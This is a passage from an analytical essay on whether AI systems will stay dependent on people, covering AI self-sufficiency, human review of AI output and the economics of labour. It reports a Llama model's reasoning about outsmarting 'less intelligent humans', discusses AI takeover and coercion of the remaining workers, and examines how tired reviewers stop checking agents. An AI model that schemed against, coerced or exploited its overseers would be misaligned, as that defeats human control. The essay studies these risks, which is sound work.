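Human wants are different because they are facts about people. Reed, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that information about what customers want doesn't exist until they make their choices. If so, a simulator in a data centre couldn't produce it, however intelligent it was. Reed offers this claim tentatively, but it is still too strong. People have been writing down what they want for centuries, and a model trained on that record can predict many of their wants, such as most patients' wish for less pain. But it can only guess whether a particular patient will accept a new drug's side effects until she has tried it. More computing power may improve the guess, but checking it requires her response.

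AI systems may not need much new human data. A system might learn most of what it needs by observing a few thousand people, without employing them or letting them decide anything.

A system can also become very capable without that information. The interpreter in *Absolute Zero* only compares answers. When Zhao and colleagues used the method on a Llama model, the model produced a passage of reasoning about outsmarting "less intelligent humans". The scoring gave the model no reason to avoid writing this, though one strange passage is not evidence of a plan. Zhao and colleagues concluded that their method still needs human oversight, even though it needs no exercises written by people.

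Only a system whose goal refers to people has to keep learning what they want. A system running a nursing home, for example, would have to keep learning this from its residents. A system built to prove theorems or produce as many chips as possible would not. It might still study people to trade with them or get around them, but only while they had something it could use or were able to interfere. The nursing-home system has a lasting reason to pay attention to people. In the off-switch game, a simple mathematical model, a similar uncertainty about what a person wants gives a machine a reason to let that person switch it off.

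## What physical work would machines still need people to do?

An AI system that wrote its own software and made its own training data would still run on chips in a building, and people keep that building running. If everyone stopped work, electricity would probably be the first problem. Grid operators constantly match supply to demand, workers deliver fuel to gas and coal plants, and crews repair the lines that storms bring down. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might last longer. But chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the data centre would have to shut down once its cooling pumps wore out. The chips would also fail, a few at a time, with nobody to replace them.

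Making new chips takes a much longer chain of work. Miners dig up quartz, and other plants refine it into silicon, which is sliced into wafers. Chip factories, known as fabs, etch circuits into the wafers. Ships, planes and trucks carry materials between these sites, often across continents, and builders put up the new data centres and power stations. Any robots that took over this work would need factories and repairs of their own. Cotra points out that better software could postpone the problem, because AI systems could distil themselves into smaller models and fit more copies on the same hardware. She expects such improvements to run out eventually, and equipment such as pumps would still need physical repairs in the meantime.

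### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's milestone, self-sufficient AI, requires AI systems and all the infrastructure behind them to be able to keep making more copies even if every human suddenly died. She proposed it in January 2026, when people were arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived and often meant different things by the term. She also wanted a milestone that bears directly on extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would be "taking themselves down with us".

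Capability alone would not meet the definition. Suppose an AI system could run power stations through robots, but people still ran them all. If the people died, the grid might fail before the system could get enough robots built. Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers are racing to automate and face little regulation. She put the chance of self-sufficiency within ten years at above 50%. If a plague killed everyone in early 2036, she wrote, the machines could probably carry on for centuries.

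In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she explains why she expects this to happen so fast. She argues that once AI systems surpass people at AI research, they will learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining task would "mainly" be to deploy AI in enough places and build enough robots for it to operate.

Lee thinks the remaining work is most of the problem. In a 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

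### Robot hands and repair bills

Lee's pessimism comes from years of writing about robots that work in public. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university at four miles an hour. They worked so well that they seemed to him about to be everywhere, and he wrote as much. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, reliability and thin profits held them back. He draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

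These examples may be a poor guide to chip factories. A fab is a private, tightly controlled building whose products are in enormous demand, whereas Starship delivers cheap lunches among pedestrians. Lee's examples fit mines and power lines better, because workers there also face weather, awkward terrain and long distances.

One of the two weaknesses he sees in present humanoid robots is their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right amount of force, so picking up an object without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record good training data about touch. Others reply that robots could compensate with different sensors, as self-driving cars do when they add radar to cameras. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI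 than by their bodies, in which case better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Even Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Lee's other concern, the cost of keeping robots working, is harder to answer. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and breaks after a few days. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. Keeping 100 million robots at work would take about five billion new ones a year if each lasted a week, but only ten million a year if each lasted a decade.

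Production of humanoid robots is growing fast. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited by Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Its count for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September, Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports. Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ widely. TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100, while a Chinese industry report cited by Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* gives over 40,000 for China alone.

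Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 robots to ship in 2026. If shipments then doubled every year, the running total would pass 100 million in 2036, the year of Cotra's imaginary plague. Omdia's forecast of over a million a year by the early 2030s is close to that path. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots, but he doesn't think a good enough prototype exists yet.

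Few of today's robots do the work that keeps AI running. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in parks and shops. Shipment figures also don't show how long robots last. In Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, said that building a prototype and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

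### The last 1% of the work

Humanoid robots may not be the best way to automate most jobs. Lee points out that a simpler robot, bolted to a factory floor, can often do 90% of a task more cheaply, as long as a person sets a box of parts beside it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs this way and hire people for the rest, so people and robots would continue to complement each other for a long time. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the remaining tasks all at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing from one broad set of training data.

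Chip factories today look more like Lee's picture. At the Arizona site of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, about 700 pods carry wafers between machines on overhead tracks. About 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff also work there, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026). Much of the work people still do in chip factories is maintenance. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, says that routinely inspecting, replacing and calibrating equipment is heavily manual and a key constraint on making factories fully autonomous.

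Chipmakers are trying to automate that as well. Samsung has set up a robotics team to take over manual work in its fabs, including maintenance, parts supply and building upkeep. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, reports that Samsung plans to test the technology in 2027 and put robots into its fabs from 2028. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* gives the industry's own estimate that automation will take eight years. Eight years from March 2026 is 2034, which is within Cotra's ten years. But the estimate covers only chipmaking, which is probably the best-funded link in the chain.

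Lee questioned whether removing people from fabs would pay much. The owner would save their salaries, but the machines might not run faster. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more fabs, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. Labour shortages support her argument. TSMC has 83,825 employees but too few workers for its expansion, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. In South Korea, Samsung and SK hynix may need 260,000 workers for new plants by 2030, and TecStudio's *Samsung e SK hynix podem precisar de 260 mil trabalhadores* (2026) reports that the government is considering bringing people back from retirement. Companies that can't hire enough people have a reason to buy robots even if the robots are no faster.

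### Know-how that nobody has written down

Even with enough capable robots, AI systems might lack the knowledge to run a fab. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the equipment and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. His reason is that so much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down. For example, thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault.

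Cotra replies that she expects companies to train AI systems on this know-how well before any such disappearance, because automating the Taiwanese engineer's job would be profitable. She also expects AI systems to become good enough learners to work out what they were never taught. They could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

There is some evidence for the first reply. TSMC says in its annual report that its internal system registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025. Samsung has built a platform that shares live production data with its equipment and parts suppliers, as a foundation for fabs run by AI, according to TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026). Such systems can record machine settings, but they are less likely to capture how a technician knows by feel that a part is seated properly. The recording also has to happen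 while the technicians are still there.

An AI system working alone would have to learn by trial and error whatever the records left out. Trial and error works well in programming because a test can take seconds. But a wafer can spend months in a fab before anyone can test the finished chips, so the system would get few attempts while its existing chips wore out. Simulations and sensors during production would help, but even a much more intelligent system would have to wait for the wafers.

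Cotra thinks that if robots fall short, superintelligent systems might instead direct laboratory work that leads to microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near making one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

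### How many people would it take?

AI systems could lose most of their dependence on people long before they lost all of it. Cotra asked Lee about a milestone short of full self-sufficiency, in which a thousand people with no special training keep an AI population going. They wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them what to do. The AI would still need people for physical labor, but not for their expertise. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

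Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people would be needed. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with a few thousand people handling the odd jobs that robots can't. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, mainly because the odd jobs are so spread out. If robots did 99% of the work at TSMC's Arizona site, 30 people might replace the present 3,000. But a remote mine in Chile might need only a twentieth of one worker's time, and someone would still have to be there whenever the robots needed help. Travelling repair crews would reduce the total, but breakdowns would last longer.

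Cotra's own guess for the present is also tens of millions. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track how the number changes, because a system that needed only a thousand people, rather than a million, could find them by coercion or by recruiting willing helpers.

### What dependence protects

Tens of millions is about 1% of humanity or less. The true figure would be higher, since workers need food, medical care and eventually successors, but most people would still not be needed. As with Butler's machines, the need for workers would protect only the workers, and even they would be at risk if the system acted on a mistaken prediction that it could run without them. Cotra expects a period when nobody is sure how replaceable the last human workers are.

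People would not be in charge merely because machines needed their work. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Workers could threaten to stop, but that would help only if enough of them could act together and survive the response. Tens of millions of people scattered around the world would be much harder to coerce than a thousand in one place.

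Dependence can also give the stronger party a reason to end it. In 2026, Samsung's chip workers won a costly dispute over bonuses. The company planned to have unmanned fabs by 2030. In *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, Saleem (2026) interprets that plan as a way to keep the workers from winning another such dispute.

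## Does a person in the loop make the result better or worse?

Much of the work people still do alongside AI systems is checking. A "human in the loop" is a person who can approve or correct what an automated process does, whether or not the process waits for her. Step 3 of Fumento's argument implies that such a person only adds delay and error, but whether that is true depends partly on how good the system is.

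Suppose a reviewer looks at every answer an AI system gives. She corrects 40% of its errors, but she also changes 2% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Over 1,000 cases, she helps a system that gets 900 right and harms one that gets 980 right:

| AI system alone | Errors she fixes | Correct answers she spoils | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 right | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 922 right (92.2%) |
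| 980 right | 8 of 20 | about 20 of 980 | about 968 right (96.8%) |

She is just as careful in both rows, but the better system gives her fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, she breaks even when

0.40 × (1 − p) = 0.02 × p

so p = 0.40 / 0.42, or about 95.2%. Above that, the system is more accurate without her. Only the ratio of her two rates matters here. If she caught twice as many errors, or spoiled half as many correct answers, the break-even point would rise to about 97.6%.

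This treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that the system screens for cancer, and that she fixes its missed tumours but also calls back some healthy women for another test. If the system gets 980 answers right, she finds eight tumours and calls back about 20 healthy women. That makes her friction if the goal is accuracy, but if the goal is to save lives, her review is worthwhile as long as finding a tumour is worth more than about two and a half needless call-backs. Her review can also do harm while raising accuracy. If the system gets 900 right, she might spare 40 healthy women a call-back but dismiss 18 real tumours, which would be far worse than the call-backs.

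### Chess teams

In chess, human help went from an asset to a burden. Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, introduced "advanced chess" in 1998, which let each player consult a program during the game. From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments let people and programs compete in any combination. Programs were already stronger than the best human players, yet teams of people and programs, known as centaurs, usually finished first. At the first tournament, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, three grandmasters working with computers and human colleagues knocked out the mostly-computer entries, but ZackS, a little-known team of two amateurs, won.

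The centaurs' advantage depended on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, a later and stronger program, to grade the moves of centaurs and of computers playing alone in the same years. Each group supplied half of the performances. Centaurs produced 85 of the top 100 when performances were ranked by how often the player chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half of the top 100 when they were ranked by average size of error. The computers' best results on average error came largely from test matches with more thinking time, so that comparison is a little unfair to the centaurs.

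The human partner in centaur chess often contributed little chess judgement. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human's main job was to decide which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Then the programs became so strong that this was no longer worthwhile. New engines built on different principles later made the choice matter again, but another program made it instead of the human.

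*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, calls a person in this position an "asymmetric error channel" because she has ever fewer chances to improve the engine's move but still has plenty of chances to spoil it. The same happens to the reviewer above 95.2%. The review also cites tournament evidence that once strong engines took part, skill at chess predicted results less well, and skill at choosing and tuning engines began to matter. People can therefore stay useful by taking on a different job, though the program that now chooses between engines suggests that this job may not last either.

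Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, simulated such teams to find out where the advantage comes from. One partner was Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players. The other was Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. If they agreed on a move, the team played it, and if they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their suggestions. With partners of nearly equal strength, each version of the team played 1,000 games against another engine:

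| Who chose the move when the partners disagreed | Share of points won |
|---|---|
| No one (Leela played alone) | 35% |
| No one (Maia played alone) | 40% |
| A strong chess engine, at its best setting | 50% |
| A program trained on the team's own results | 54% |
| An "oracle" that could simulate the opponent's replies | 80% |

The trained program did better than the chess engine, although it was given only the board position and not the two moves it was choosing between. It had learned which partner tended to do better in such positions. The engine was a far better player, and at its deepest search it would have won 94% of the points by choosing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suspect that the engine misjudged its teammates, because it rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself.

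When Shoresh and Loewenstein paired Maia with stronger versions of Leela, the gains shrank. In the two most unevenly matched teams, only the oracle still did better than Leela alone, and no real manager could know the opponent's replies in advance. No people took part in these games, so the results are better evidence of how partners with different strengths combine than of how well a human would manage the team.

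### Experiments beyond chess

Experiments with people on other tasks show the same pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare experiments with different scoring, they expressed every difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

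On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

One of the experiments shows the split especially clearly, because the researchers used the same set-up and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

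| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. With the birds, they corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. That would explain the figures, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

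Most of those systems were older kinds of AI, so the same three researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), they had AI agents find and read the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026, the agents had included 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The pattern was the same as in the first analysis, though almost all the studies were different.

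The second figure is less certain than the first. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the shortfall drops to 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The benchmark is also slightly too high, because whichever of the two scored higher in a given experiment was probably a bit lucky, and an employer who had to choose between them in advance might choose wrongly. As in the opening example, the shortfall could grow as models improve.

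In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, plausibly because a person who never works on the part the machine does better can't make it worse. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and teams that divide their work may also differ from other teams in ways that affect the result. Their earlier analysis found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts in advance, and the average gain was small and could easily have been due to chance.

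### Breast screening and forecasting

Studies outside the laboratory often leave out one of the comparisons needed to judge the human contribution. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

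The radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the pairs without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, and reading took less time with AI. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* cites estimates that, of the cancers found between screenings, radiologists could have spotted 20–30% on the previous mammogram. In the trial, such cancers appeared in 1.55 of every 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 of every 1,000 screened without it. The difference, about one woman in 5,000, could be due to chance. The trial showed that the rate with AI was not more than 20% higher, which was all it was designed to establish.

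This is strong evidence that adding AI and reducing the reading done by radiologists can improve screening. It doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. In effect, Gommers and colleagues applied Cotra's removal test to the AI but not to the radiologists. The trial also had no group with a single radiologist and no AI, so it can't separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of help in reading them.

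Forecasting contests measure people alone and AI alone but don't test the two together. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still did better individually than every bot.

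The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

The near parity between people and bots is promising for joint teams. If two equally good forecasters have no consistent bias and make unrelated errors, averaging their forecasts halves the expected squared error, a common measure of accuracy. Averaging still beats the better forecaster if the other's expected squared error is less than three times as large. If they make the same errors, averaging doesn't help. The contest scores don't show how much the errors of people and bots overlap. Adding weak members does seem to hurt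 a team, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of the best ten did.

### How checking wears down the checker

The reviewer in the opening example always catches 40% of errors, but a real one might start at 40% and get worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue this about people who supervise AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. These supervisors may have to approve one action after another while the agent produces plans and reasoning faster than anyone can read them.

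After enough requests, people stop looking closely at what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. They also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. Over time, they lose skills they no longer practise. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called the result an "irony of automation". As a system takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so she is least prepared when she has to step in.

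Fatigue and loss of skill affect accuracy differently. A tired reviewer who approves everything leaves a system that was right 90% of the time at 90%, but the danger is that everyone believes someone has checked its work. An unskilled reviewer may keep making changes. If she now catches only 10% of the same system's errors but still spoils 2% of its correct answers, she fixes 10 and spoils 18 in 1,000 cases. Accuracy drops to 89.2%, and her break-even point falls from 95.2% to 83.3%.

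Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident, easy summaries, which would make later errors harder to catch.

Mitchell and colleagues propose, in part, slowing things down on purpose. A reviewer might have to write down her own answer before she sees the agent's, or explicitly verify a step before the agent does something with serious consequences. Less important actions could go through in batches or without approval, so that she has attention left for the decisions that need it. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly work without AI to keep up their skills. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to measure how many she catches. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind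 of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results against her. It is unclear whether employers have reason to pay for any of these measures.

This is a position paper with no new experiments. The evidence it cites is strongest for automation bias and for anchoring, in which people agree with a machine more often if they see its answer before forming their own. Researchers have tested both experimentally. The evidence on lasting harm is thinner. One study measured weaker connectivity in the brains of people writing essays with a language model, but that doesn't show that they had lost a skill. Much of the evidence that supervising coding agents is numbing comes from users' own accounts. The feedback loop is a conjecture, and the paper lists remedies from earlier research, along with a few new proposals, for others to evaluate on agents.

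Critics could reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. A stronger objection is that Fumento could accept all their evidence and still conclude that the reviewer should go. Mitchell and colleagues want to fix her job because they don't expect AI systems to become reliable enough to work unchecked. If they are wrong, better working conditions would only raise the break-even point, and the systems could still pass it.

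### When a second opinion is worth having

A person can catch a machine's errors only if she doesn't make the same ones and knows when to trust her own judgment over the machine's. Suppose that in the hotel experiment, a review that fooled the AI was no more likely than any other to fool a person. Both would be wrong on the same 12% or so of reviews (27% of 45%). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on the other 88%, far more than the 69% that the person and the AI got right together.

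This calculation can overstate how much human talent is wasted, because it gives a high figure even when a coin replaces the person. A coin is right half the time about whether a review is fake, and its errors are unrelated to the AI's, so an AI and a coin could together be right 86.5% of the time if someone knew when to believe the coin. Nobody knows that, so the coin doesn't help. The oracle's 80% in the chess simulation calls for similar caution, because it depends on knowing what the opponent will do.

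A human reviewer can improve the result if she can tell when to intervene. Suppose a system gets 980 of 1,000 cases right, and 20 of the cases are handwritten prescriptions, of which it misreads half. If the reviewer checks every case, she introduces more errors than she fixes, and accuracy falls from 98% to 96.8%. If she checks only the handwritten ones, she fixes four errors and introduces almost none, and accuracy rises to about 98.4%. Her review helps with handwriting because the system is much less accurate there than it is overall. This advantage may be temporary, though, since developers who learn about the weak spot can train the system to read handwriting.

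Better training won't give a system facts it has no access to. A patient may tell her pharmacist at the counter that she has stopped taking one of her drugs. He can then do better on her prescription than a system with far more knowledge of pharmacology. But he could also enter this in her record, and then the system would have it too. He would still be useful as the person patients talk to, even if nobody needed him to approve the dose.

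## Could people stay economically useful if machines can do all work?

The pharmacist might be worth employing even if an AI system did every part of his job better, as long as the system had something more valuable to do. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which economists first used to explain trade between countries. Under this principle, each task goes to whoever gives up the least by doing it, even if someone else could do it better.

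Noah Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, imagines an amount of computing power that could produce either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. Suppose the doctor could also spend the hour on engineering, but would produce just $50 worth:

| AI system does | Doctor does | Total value |
|---|---|---|
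| Medicine ($1,000) | Engineering ($50) | $1,050 |
| Engineering ($2,000) | Nothing | $2,000 |
| Engineering ($2,000) | Medicine ($200) | $2,200 |

The AI is five times as good as the doctor at medicine but forty times as good at engineering, so the best plan is for her to see the patient while the AI does the engineering. Her work adds $200, so anyone who pays her less than that makes a profit.

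The example doesn't guarantee that she can live on her pay. If food and rent cost her $250 for every hour she works, hiring her is still profitable, but she can't afford to take the job. *Why I'm worried about job loss* (2026) points out that comparative advantage implies that some human labour will keep some value, but implies nothing about wages or the number of jobs.

The doctor also only has work because the AI is busy. If anyone could rent more of the same computing power for $100 an hour, patients could see the AI for about $100. Even if five of her appointments did as much good as one of the AI's, she could charge no more than $20 for each. In many jobs, five poor attempts aren't worth one good one. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, points out that human workers also use up the other resources a job requires. A human surgeon needs an operating theatre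 and a patient, and if an AI surgeon has a higher success rate, the patient may not want the human even for free.

Smith answers that AI will always have more valuable uses elsewhere, because a richer economy keeps finding new ones. But if suppliers compete, the price of computing power can't stay far above the cost of adding more, however many uses there are. Smith's argument therefore works only if something limits AI without also limiting people. The difficulty of making chips might be such a limit. Land and energy aren't, because people need them too, and Smith favours restricting how much of them data centres can use.

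### Why growth would stop depending on people

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models what happens if computing power keeps growing. He assumes that AI systems can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, which for physical jobs includes energy and machinery. In his model, extra computing power can make up even for the lack of a therapist's human touch.

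Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and doing science. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or, Restrepo suggests, academic economics.

Machines would end up doing at least some of the work in every bottleneck, even if comparative advantage first led people to specialise in one. If people ran the power stations and machines did everything else, the supply of electricity would stand still because the number of people is fixed. Factories and laboratories would keep expanding as computing power grew, and another power station would eventually become so valuable that someone would use machines to run it. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so only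 supplementary work can stay entirely human.

A small invented economy shows what this does to output. It has two bottleneck tasks, and

output = √(amount of task 1 × amount of task 2)

There are 100 workers, who can each do one unit of either task. Machines can do 10,000 units of work, but at first only on task 1. Everyone therefore works on task 2, and output is √(10,000 × 100) = 1,000. Then the machines become able to do task 2 as well. Output is now highest when all 10,100 units of work are split equally between the tasks, which gives √(5,050 × 5,050) = 5,050, or half the total. Output now depends on the sum of machine work and human work rather than their product.

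| | Machines can do one task | Machines can do both |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the workers | 1,000 | 5,050 |
| Output without the workers | 0 | 5,000 |
| What one more worker adds (the wage) | about 5 | 0.5 |
| Share of output that goes to workers | 50% | 1% |

Once machines can do both tasks, a worker is worth exactly one unit of machine work, and no employer will pay more than that. In Restrepo's full model, the most a person can earn is the value of the computing power needed to do the hardest work they can do. Workers in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn even less, because otherwise automating those jobs would be profitable.

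Wages in the example fall by 90% because computing power was already plentiful when the machines learned the last task. Restrepo finds that if computing power is scarce, employers automate gradually and total wages rise as they do. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek expects something closer to the example. He thinks wages will probably rise until automation reaches some threshold and then collapse.

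The limit on wages could fall quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If replacing a particular worker cost $1.3 million a year and that cost fell at the same rate, it would be $100,000 a year later and less than $8,000 the year after that. The cost of replacing workers may not fall as fast as the cost of benchmark performance, and in Restrepo's model the computing power needed for each task eventually stops falling. Still, a worker might go very quickly from being too expensive to replace to being unable to live on her pay.

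### How small could labour's share become?

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Taking 10<sup>17</sup>, ten billion people amount to

10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>27</sup> operations per second

If the world's total computing power were 10<sup>30</sup>, people would supply about 0.1% of it, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, could be no higher than that. Restrepo puts the present capacity of the world's computers at 10<sup>21</sup>, so reaching 10<sup>30</sup> would take a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary, so the share could be between 0.01% and 1%. This range is based on the assumption that replacing a worker takes as much computing power as her brain has. Well-designed software might need far less,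 which would make the share even smaller.

Workers' share of income can become tiny without their pay falling, for example if wages stay the same while output grows a thousandfold. In standard models of growth, the size of the population limits how many researchers there can be, and so how fast technology improves. Once machines do the research, growth can continue even while the population shrinks. Restrepo's title comes from a contrast between today's economy, which would collapse if half of us stopped working, and the automated economy, where "we would not be missed".

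People in this model still never become friction. Removing them always lowers output, if only slightly, so the economy never reaches what Cotra calls supremacy. But this follows from Restrepo's assumption that human work adds to machine work. People in the model can't delay a machine or spoil its output, as a real reviewer can by changing right answers to wrong ones.

### Objections to Restrepo

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy without AI or computers, as long as labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In the invented economy, 100 workers with no machines would divide themselves between the two tasks, produce 50 units and earn 0.5 each. They earn the same amount after full automation, which is the minimum under Restrepo's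 argument and a tenth of what they earned when machines could do only one task.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection in *Discussion*, their published comments on the paper. Workers already use a great deal of automation, so a comparison with an economy that has none doesn't show that they will gain from further automation. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

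They also question whether doubling labour and computing power would double output, since the economy also needs materials such as rare earth minerals. Restrepo concedes that scarce resources weaken the guarantee, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them. Total income from wages and scarce resources together would still rise, but someone who owns no land might not share in the gain.

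It is uncertain how much a scarcity of land would matter. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard formula in which the numbers of workers and machines grow but the amount of land is fixed. If landowners receive 5% of income, a thousandfold increase in both workers (human and AI) and machines lowers wages by about 29%, and a millionfold increase halves them. Better technology could easily make up for that. But the formula keeps the landowners' share at 5% however crowded the economy gets. If machines can't operate with less land each, the share will rise and wages will fall further. Epoch AI also expects technology to reach physical limits eventually, and guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance within a century.

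Another of the discussants' objections, more hopeful for workers, is that sport depends on human struggle, so a machine that can outrun an athlete hasn't replaced her. Thompson and colleagues don't think this would hold back growth, which depends only on getting enough of the other tasks done. But people spend more of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer, and Restrepo's assumptions rule out such shifts. If rich people mostly wanted services from other people, the labour share might not collapse. Restrepo doubts that many patients would insist on a human therapist when they could have a tireless team of superhuman ones, which seems right for medicine, though not for sports like football.

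Finally, Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power will grow fast enough for any of this to happen soon. Annual improvement in ordinary processors slowed from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–2018, though the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for decades at some tasks it can already do, even if the cost of computer vision halved every year. The thirteenfold annual fall that Epoch AI measured is equivalent to almost four years of halving. The two figures are for different costs, but this objection looks weaker than it did in 2025.

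### What if machines run out of work?

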